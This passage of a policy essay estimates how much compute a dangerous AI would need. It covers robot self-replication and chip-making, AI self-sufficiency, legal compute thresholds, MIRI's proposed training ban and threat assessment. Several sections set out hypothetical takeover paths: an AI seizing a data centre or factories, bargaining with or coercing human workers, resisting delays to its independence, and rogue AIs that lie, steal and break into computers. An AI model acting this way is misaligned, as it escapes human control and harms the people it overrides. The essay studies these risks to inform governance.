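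In his scenario, a single robot builds copies of itself from scrap, and twenty doublings would produce about a million robots. The plan would fail if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it.

If a robot's controller ran on ten thousand H100s, it would draw 7 megawatts. A 400-watt solar panel produces perhaps 80 watts averaged over day and night, so each robot would need about 88,000 panels for its controller alone. If Byrnes is right that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough for human-level thought, the controller would be a single gaming card, which would need about six panels, plus batteries for the night.

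Cannell's estimate falls in between. His 1,000 chips would draw a megawatt and need 12,500 panels, but they could run about 1,000 copies of the AI. A lone robot could hardly build that much from scrap, but a thousand robots starting beside a working data centre would need only 12 or 13 panels each.

Robots already on sale suggest that controlling movement takes far fewer than 10,000 chips. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer released in 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws at most 130 watts. That same year Figure, which makes humanoid robots, described Helix, a control system that runs entirely on low-power chips inside the robot. One of its models, with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second. Another, with only 80 million, adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

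Byrnes suggests a similar arrangement in a footnote to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. An autopilot would handle basic movements and consult the AGI only about difficult decisions, so one AGI could direct several robots. He points out that this changes the number of chips per robot only by a constant factor. If that factor were 100, a requirement of 10,000 chips would fall to 100, which is still too many for a scrapyard.

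Figure showed Helix putting away groceries, which is a much easier task than building a robot out of a car. Salvaged motors also come in the wrong sizes and wear out, and a hand that can thread a wire is hard to make from door panels. So compute may not be the main obstacle to Byrnes's scenario.

### Replacing the chips

Salvage could also supply chips for some time. Owners usually assume that a graphics chip has a useful life of six years, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's V100, which is nearly ten years old, can still run some medium-sized language models. An AI that needed 1,000 working chips and took over Colossus 2 would have hundreds of spares for each one. Salvage would only postpone the problem, because power supplies, pumps and the spares themselves would also fail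 in time.

New chips of that kind are among the hardest things people make. The silicon has to be at least 99.9999999% pure, and a wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months in the factory. The finest patterns require a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, each with more than 100,000 parts, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. In 2021, a student named Sam Zeloof made chips in his parents' garage with second-hand laboratory equipment and silicon he had bought, but they had about a hundred transistors each, while an RTX 4090 has 76 billion.

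An AI that needed less compute could use chips from a simpler factory. Older chips can also make up for their slowness in numbers, but the electricity adds up. For a controller that needs 10^14 FLOP/s, the rough figures are:

| Chip | Number needed | Power | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 2022 | about 1 | 450 watts | 6 |
| GTX 680, a gaming card from 2012 | 33 | 6.4 kilowatts | 80 |
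| Desktop processor, 1999 | 100,000 | 2.5 megawatts | 31,000 |

Manufacturers made the GTX 680 without extreme ultraviolet light, so an AI could do without the hardest machine, but it would need 14 times as much electricity. With 1999 technology, it would be close to the 10,000-chip case that Byrnes considers hopeless. Even the factories of 1999 relied on other industries for pure chemicals, precise lenses and filtered air.

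If the true computing requirement were much lower, physical self-sufficiency would be easier, because each robot would use less electricity and replacing its controller would take less industry. Yudkowsky's 286, for example, has 134,000 transistors, and an AI that could run on one would need only a chip factory with 1982 technology to replace it.

### An estimate of more than a century

Few people have studied everything an AI would have to do for itself. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 "self-sustaining technologies", from repairing hardware and finding raw materials to sensing, learning and communicating. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, had language models rate each one's difficulty on a five-point scale. Level 1 meant it would take a few months to several years to achieve, level 3 a few decades, and level 5 possibly more than a century.

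The models rated each technology under four conditions. In four of the five runs, the difficulty rose as people gave less help:

| Condition | Help from people | Typical result in those four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | on the spot | several decades |
| Remote support | supplies and remote operation | many technologies in just under a century |
| No support on Earth | none | two runs gave a century or more for many technologies, and two gave decades to a century for most |
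| No support in space | none, once people have solved the basic problems of building there | more than a century |

Yamakawa concludes that an AI would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent at the current level of technology, mainly because of the hardware. Self-replication, which includes making new chips, was among the hardest items in every run. An AI that lacked any essential technology would eventually stop working, so the total time depends on the one that takes longest.

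The fifth run, one of two with Google's Gemini, gave the opposite order, with independence in space rated the easiest condition and full human support the hardest. Most technologies in space got a rating of 2.5, which implies a few decades. Yamakawa suggests reasons why this order might be right, such as plentiful solar energy and the absence of competition with people. But the other Gemini run agreed with the ChatGPT runs, so the reversal may be noise.

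Language models' ratings are weak evidence here. The models have no record of successful forecasts about self-sustaining machines, and they learned from overlapping text, so agreement between them means little. ChatGPT also helped draw up the list of technologies it later rated. The English version of the question describes the two conditions without human support identically, although this may be a translation error. Yamakawa warns readers against trusting the ratings too much, but notes that human predictions about the distant future often lack clear reasoning too.

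The list also combines different needs. It includes ethical judgement by human standards, which the models rated as extremely hard without people but which a machine doesn't need to repair a solar panel. The "current level of technology" for these ratings was also that of 2023 or earlier. Yamakawa acknowledges that the ratings neglect one likely source of speed. Research on learning methods takes place inside computers, so AIs could accelerate it and use the results to accelerate it further. Faster computers don't speed up experiments on physical hardware in the same way.

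### Starting from existing industry

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, that an AI could start with the computers, factories and laboratories people have already built. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anything from people. They also point out that a handful of humans on the savannah eventually built a technological civilisation without such a head start.

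This is a good answer to the claim that an AI must invent a chip industry before it becomes dangerous. It is also a reason to be cautious about Yamakawa's century, because an AI that takes over a working chip factory only has to learn to run and repair it. But human history is a poor guide to the time required. People took tens of thousands of years to get from the savannah to the first chip factory, and billions of them were alive by then. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI far more capable than people, so we can infer little from their argument about the modest systems that might fit on a gaming card.

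More compute would help such an AI with some parts of the work. It could direct more robots at once, find faults sooner, plan mines and railways better, choose more informative experiments, and run more copies of itself. The book's companion website estimates that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, and an AI can add copies as fast as it can find chips.

Other parts of the work would take almost as long with a thousand times the compute. Ore has to travel from the mine to the smelter, concrete has to harden, and a wafer still needs weeks of processing. Suppose a robot needs 30 days to build a copy of itself, and spends ten of them waiting for its controller to compute what to do next. Twenty doublings, which turn one robot into about a million, would then take 600 days. An infinitely fast controller would reduce that to 400 days, and only better tools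 or methods could reduce it further. If the physical work took a year per copy, reaching a million robots would take 20 years even with that controller.

An AI that took over existing industry would still need human workers, thousands by Cotra's estimate or tens of millions by Lee's. Until robots could replace them, these workers could refuse to cooperate, and the AI might have to offer them something in return for their work. Yamakawa suggests that people could keep this bargaining power longer by delaying the technologies that would make AI independent, but warns that an AI intent on surviving might resist the delay.

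## What the estimates mean for compute limits and threat assessment

Governments already use training compute to decide which AI models need oversight. The main laws in Europe and the United States impose duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, but none bans training runs for their size. Their upper thresholds are 10 to 100 times the level above which MIRI wants training banned.

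### Thresholds in force

| Law | Training compute | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic tier | 10^23 FLOP | in force, with fines since August 2026 | technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | in force, with fines since August 2026 | testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | in force since January 2026 | transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days |
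| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | starts on 1 January 2027 | transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold is as capable as the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, but can argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

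The two American laws count fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Both place heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Few models are large enough for the American laws to apply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data in May 2026, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answers many biology questions better than the typical specialist, but it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below even the EU's upper threshold. The larger version of the Evo 2 DNA model took less than half as much compute.

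Legislators knew about this gap. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. The current thresholds, which are not estimates of the least compute a dangerous AI needs, mostly identify companies that can afford the paperwork and are likely to reach new abilities first.

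People also disagree about which way the thresholds should move. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though dozens of models were about to pass 10^25, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Raising the threshold makes sense if regulators want to pick out the most advanced models, because the frontier keeps moving up. But to catch every model that can do some particular dangerous thing, they would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

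### MIRI's proposed ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the treaty and try to bring in every other country.

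MIRI's *Summary* adds a ban on post-training above a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a monitored run would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and a new international body could pause it. The body could also authorise some specialised runs above the usual limits, such as those for medicine.

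The treaty would control chips too. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. As a last resort, the treaty would allow countries to attack a facility developing ASI.

MIRI would prefer to limit what AIs can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until someone has trained it, and by then it might be impossible to contain. Compute can be estimated in advance, but nobody knows how much would be needed for ASI, or for an AI that can do AI research by itself. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore set the threshold for its proposed ban somewhat below the compute used for good open models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP,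 even though it didn't consider the best models of 2025 dangerous enough to justify a ban by themselves.

MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble. The first bet is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to create ASI with the methods and data available when the treaty starts. Monitors would probably allow only those methods in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The second bet is that illegal research won't make ASI possible with runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor.

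These limits would have considerable drawbacks. Gemma 2 27B is a useful and apparently harmless chatbot that took 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and new models like it would be illegal unless developers learned to train them with less compute. Training a model like Evo 2 would require special permission. But people could keep using existing models, and a training run the size of AlphaFold 2's, 3 × 10^21 FLOP, would not need monitoring.

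MIRI says that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The calculation assumes that each chip runs at 990 trillion FLOP/s, its peak speed at 16-bit precision, for the entire time:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

Real training runs don't reach peak speed, and at 40% of it the same run would take five years. But an H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, and MIRI's cost estimates assume 8-bit training at half the peak speed, which also gives 730 days. The figure is therefore reasonable for someone who can train well at lower precision.

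The same 16 chips would reach the smaller totals much sooner:

| Training total | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts | 7 days |
| 6 × 10^22 FLOP, one estimate for a human upbringing | 44 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, the limit for post-training | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, the ban | 2 years |
| 10^26 FLOP, the American thresholds | 200 years |

MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters this small. The ban at 10^24 would therefore be much easier to enforce than the monitoring at 10^22. If someone discovered how to train an AI as efficiently as a person learns, a hidden cluster of legal size could train one in six or seven weeks.

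### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous ability takes C FLOP to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it takes C / r^t. It reaches a threshold T after:

t = ln(C / T) ÷ ln(r)

If the danger first appears at 10^26 FLOP, C / T is 100 for a ban at 10^24. At the threefold yearly fall estimated for text prediction, the ban would last 4.2 years. At MIRI's own catch-up estimates, it would last between one and two:

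| Threshold | 3-fold a year | 20-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 9 months | 7 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 years | 3.1 years | 2.2 years |

In this example, lowering the threshold 100-fold, from 10^24 to 10^22, only doubles how long it lasts. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more. If efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, Gundlach's figure for the small-model speedrun, the ban at 10^24 would last almost ten years.

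The compute needed for a dangerous AI would also fall before the treaty took effect, which MIRI imagined happening one to two years after the agreement was published. If the requirement fell 20-fold a year, a danger that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^23 in two years, so the ban's threshold would be too high on its first day. If it fell threefold a year, the requirement would still be about 10^25. MIRI plans for this to some extent. The new body could lower the thresholds, and in an emergency its director could lower them for up to 30 days without the approval of the two leading governments.

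Repeatedly lowering a compute limit would eventually require governments to police home computers. One RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year performs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A ban that began at 10^24 FLOP would have to reach that level in two years to keep pace with a 20-fold yearly fall in the compute needed, or in five and a half years if the fall were threefold.

These calculations probably make a treaty look weaker than it would be, because the fast rates come from years when nothing restricted research. MIRI's treaty would restrict research into methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to train general-purpose AIs. If that worked, the compute needed would fall more slowly, and a ban would stay effective longer. The proposal therefore depends on the research restrictions, but they are much harder to enforce than the hardware limits, because an idea about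 training can be tried first on a small model and written down in a few pages.

### If the minimum is already very low

A reader of MIRI's explanation thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to create ASI. One H100 could do that much computation in about 28 hours, and a gaming card could do it in less than three weeks. No government could prevent computation on that scale, so the reader argued that people should plan for a world in which nobody has to prevent it.

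This is a good argument against relying on a training limit alone. A limit could still be useful, because nobody knows whether so little compute is enough. The brain comparison suggests that a human upbringing takes 600 times as much. If there is, say, a 10% chance that the minimum is too low for governments to police, a limit could help in the other 90% of cases.

The objection is stronger if a ban uses political effort that could have gone to something that works in both cases, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. It would also be a mistake to treat the ban as assurance that no small project could succeed. Another reader objected that MIRI's figures might seem extreme because they fall far below anything regulators currently consider "frontier". But the existing thresholds reflect what was politically possible, as that reader suspected, and offer little guidance about safety.

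### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023. It did worse on benchmarks than Llama 3 8B, which was released the following year with less than a twentieth of the parameters. By the usual formula, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama, so a threshold between those figures would have covered only the weaker model. Hooker suggested that governments should at least let thresholds move over time and combine them with other measures of risk.

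Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, also wrote in 2024 that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but the best available first filter. Developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a compute threshold exempts almost everyone who isn't building large models. Regulators should then examine the models above the threshold, and shouldn't decide from compute alone which precautions each one needs.

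The EU's system is close to this. It presumes that models above a compute threshold pose systemic risk, but developers can object and regulators can designate smaller models. Heim and Koessler's defence works best for large new models, where the main harm from a mistake is an unnecessary test. It works less well for small models, because a dangerous one below the threshold won't be tested unless somebody has another reason to test it.

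Distillation makes such mistakes more likely. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of a larger model's answers takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, using the same formula. Sixteen H100s could do this in under 32 hours, and the training run would be well below MIRI's threshold for monitoring. The resulting model might have abilities that first required a training run a hundred thousand times larger.

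An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed the clause. CSIS thinks they realised that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. In the EU, the original model's compute counts towards a distilled model's total (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This prevents developers from using distillation to stay under compute limits if regulators can tell where a model came from, but someone who secretly copied a model's answers would have a good reason to hide it.

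Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. The rule protects thousands of harmless businesses that adapt models. But removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that threshold, so the original provider has to think about misuse before publishing the parameters.

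Training thresholds also ignore how much compute people use to run a model. The same file can answer one question on a gaming PC or run as thousands of agents in a data centre. In November 2026 Newsom proposed a limit that would address part of this. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap the computing power a company gives to AIs doing AI research. In early December the plan was still only a set of recommendations. The cap would target the danger that AIs will rapidly improve their successors, but it would not restrict a finished model on a single machine. A large company's data centres are also easier to inspect than a home.

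### A limit on every computer

Cogliati's answer to the risk from small computers is to limit all computers, returning to the home computers of 1985. He regards this as one of several options. Others include letting an AGI take control, or banning only very powerful computers and hoping that an AGI needs one. He doesn't know which option people should choose, but writes that he would gladly trade his own PC for a machine with 512 kilobytes of memory if that removed the danger from AI and nuclear weapons.

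In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati distinguishes engineering controls from administrative ones. A computer too small to run a dangerous program is an engineering control, because it works even if the user is careless or malicious. A rule against running the program is an administrative control, which works only if people obey it. This is a reason to prefer very small computers, provided that nobody can connect many of them.

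To create that world, however, governments would have to collect billions of phones and PCs, and Cogliati expects that they would also have to restrict the lithography machines that print chips. Anyone who hid a gaming PC would own a machine far more powerful than any legal one. The limit would do enormous harm to medicine, science and ordinary life, and its guarantee would depend on his estimate that an AGI cannot fit in 2 MiB. His proposal is more useful as an illustration of how strict a limit would have to be to exclude every AGI program with reasonable confidence.

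Cogliati notes that he, Byrnes and Yudkowsky have all estimated that a high-end PC, or something smaller, is probably enough to run an AGI. MIRI's compute limits are so much higher that they probably wouldn't prevent one from running. Cogliati thinks the limits make more sense as a way to prevent superintelligence.

### Could a limit exclude only the good AIs?

Cogliati raised another problem in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*. He argues that the minimum hardware for an ethical AGI, meaning one that can correctly choose actions that don't harm others, is probably greater than the minimum for any AGI. His reason is that someone could shrink an ethical AGI by removing the parts that work out whom its actions would hurt. For example, an AI that takes whatever atoms it can reach doesn't need to know who is using them.

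If a government sets its compute limit between A and E and everybody obeys it, people can still build an AGI but not an ethical one, so any AGI they build will be dangerous. Making a limit stricter could therefore be a mistake if it moves the limit from above E to between A and E.

One commenter replied that the position of E makes no difference, because an AGI picked more or less at random is almost certain to be unethical. Cogliati agreed that this would follow if the chance of a good outcome were practically zero. But he argued that if the chance were 10%, a limit above E would preserve it, while a limit in the gap would remove it.

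But a stricter limit also makes it less likely that anyone will build an AGI, as Cogliati himself notes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds one under the looser limit, and 90% of AGIs built under it are unethical. The chance of a disaster is then 45%. Under a stricter limit in the gap, every AGI is unethical, so that limit is worse only if the chance of building one stays above 45%. A limit that lowered the chance by less than five percentage points would be a failure anyway.

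Another commenter pointed out that E could fall with better technology. An ethical AGI might need a thousand times A with today's methods, but only twice A once researchers understood how neural networks work. A temporary ban would then give them time to close most of the gap. Cogliati replied that he meant the minimum with any possible technology, which never changes. But policy has to deal with what people can build now, so the commenter's version seems more relevant.

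The size of the gap between A and E is also unknown. If ethical judgement takes up little of an AGI's memory, the gap is small, and a government would be unlikely to set its limit there by accident. Cogliati's argument is strongest against a permanent limit enforced so well that only a few tiny AGIs are possible. It has little bearing on a ban like MIRI's, which is meant to last until people know how to make an ASI safe.

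### Do defenders with bigger computers make small AIs safe?

A model on a gaming PC will normally be weaker than the best models in data centres. If the danger depends on relative capability, defenders with those stronger models could keep small AIs harmless however clever they became. But some abilities may be dangerous even when defenders have better models, and those would become more dangerous once enough people had them.

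Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown wrote in 2023 that greater efficiency lets more people reach a given level of performance and also lets the largest developers reach new levels. Those developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first. They and their governments can use the time before the ability spreads to find out how the danger works and prepare for it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, has called this period an "adaptation buffer".

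On public tests, models that fit on a gaming graphics card have trailed the leading models by 6 to 12 months, and the real lag may be longer. In that time, a software company could use a leading model to find and fix flaws in its code. Laboratories could screen orders for dangerous DNA, and governments could stockpile masks and improve ventilation. Unlike a ban, these measures also help if someone develops a dangerous model undetected.

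The buffer only helps if people use it. Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw that NotPetya exploited more than three months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators first authorised an mRNA vaccine almost eleven months later. A bigger computer could have saved no more than a few days of design. Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time, and then people had to distribute billions of doses.

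Byrnes doubts that helpful AIs will protect people from dangerous ones, even if the helpful ones have much more compute. His 2022 post on defending the world against out-of-control AGIs gives several reasons besides the failure to ban gain-of-function research. An attacker can choose one weak point, while defenders have to protect everything people depend on. Helpful AIs have to obey laws and wait for people to approve their plans, but a rogue AI can steal, lie and break into computers. Some effective defences, such as having an AI watch what everyone does with their graphics cards, would be illegal or deeply unpopular. The people in charge of the largest AIs might also disagree about the danger or have other priorities.

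Those reasons are persuasive for pandemics, since one release could be enough and the physical defences are slow. They are less persuasive for cyberattacks, where defenders can examine the source code first and send a fix to millions of machines. For an attempt to take power, relative capability matters most, so an AI confined to a few gaming PCs would start at a severe disadvantage.

People can become less safe even if gaming PCs always stay a year behind data centres, because the PCs will keep reaching abilities that only data centres had the year before. If a danger depends on a fixed level of ability, the lag determines how long people have to prepare. Giving defenders more compute won't extend that time unless they use it to build working protections.

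### When compute can rule out a threat

Someone assessing a threat may know what hardware a group has but not what programs it runs. Hardware alone rules out a dangerous AI in very few cases. One such case is an isolated device with 64 kilobytes of writable memory, if Cogliati's argument about language is right. For anything as powerful as a phone, the assessor has to assume something about the methods available.

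Training is the easiest case to assess. With known methods, a group with 16 H100s would take 200 years to train a model that needs 10^26 FLOP. If the requirement fell 20-fold a year, the same chips would take ten years after one year of progress, and six months after two. The assessor can reasonably conclude that the group won't train such a model from scratch this year, but that conclusion will soon be out of date. It also doesn't cover models that the group could download, steal or distil, so it is usually more urgent to find out which models the group can get.

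Limited memory may not stop someone from running a large model on a PC. A model with a trillion parameters won't fit on a gaming card, but its owner can keep it on a solid-state drive and load parts as needed. If each token uses 20 gigabytes of parameters, a drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second can supply the parameters for one token about every three seconds, so the PC could write up to 10,000 tokens in eight hours. That is too slow for a fast cyberattack but enough for a detailed answer about a failed experiment.

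Limited hardware is therefore better evidence against threats that need speed or many copies than against threats that need neither. A group with one server can't run a million AI agents on it, whatever model it has. An assessor should still check whether the agents could rent more machines or break into them, as the laboratory worm did. The number of robots and chip factories is more informative about physical self-sufficiency than the number of FLOP.

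Only tests of a model's abilities can show whether it is dangerous at a particular task, but its training compute can help decide whether to test it early. A sensible compute threshold for testing would be well below the lowest training compute known to have produced the ability. If that was 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, a threshold meant to last a year should be 5 × 10^23 FLOP or lower. Distilled models and specialised biology models need testing even below that threshold, because compute is an especially poor guide to what they can do.

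The tests should resemble what an attacker would do. For an open-weight model, that includes removing its refusals and training it further for the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. The model should also have access to suitable tools and other models, and enough time to use them. Exam questions can identify models that need further testing, but only a large enough trial with novices can show whether a model helps them.

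A model's failure on a test of dangerous capabilities is only provisional evidence of safety, and an open model's parameters will still be available when somebody finds a better way to use it. Assessors should therefore date their negative results and repeat the tests when methods improve, even if the model and the computer haven't changed.
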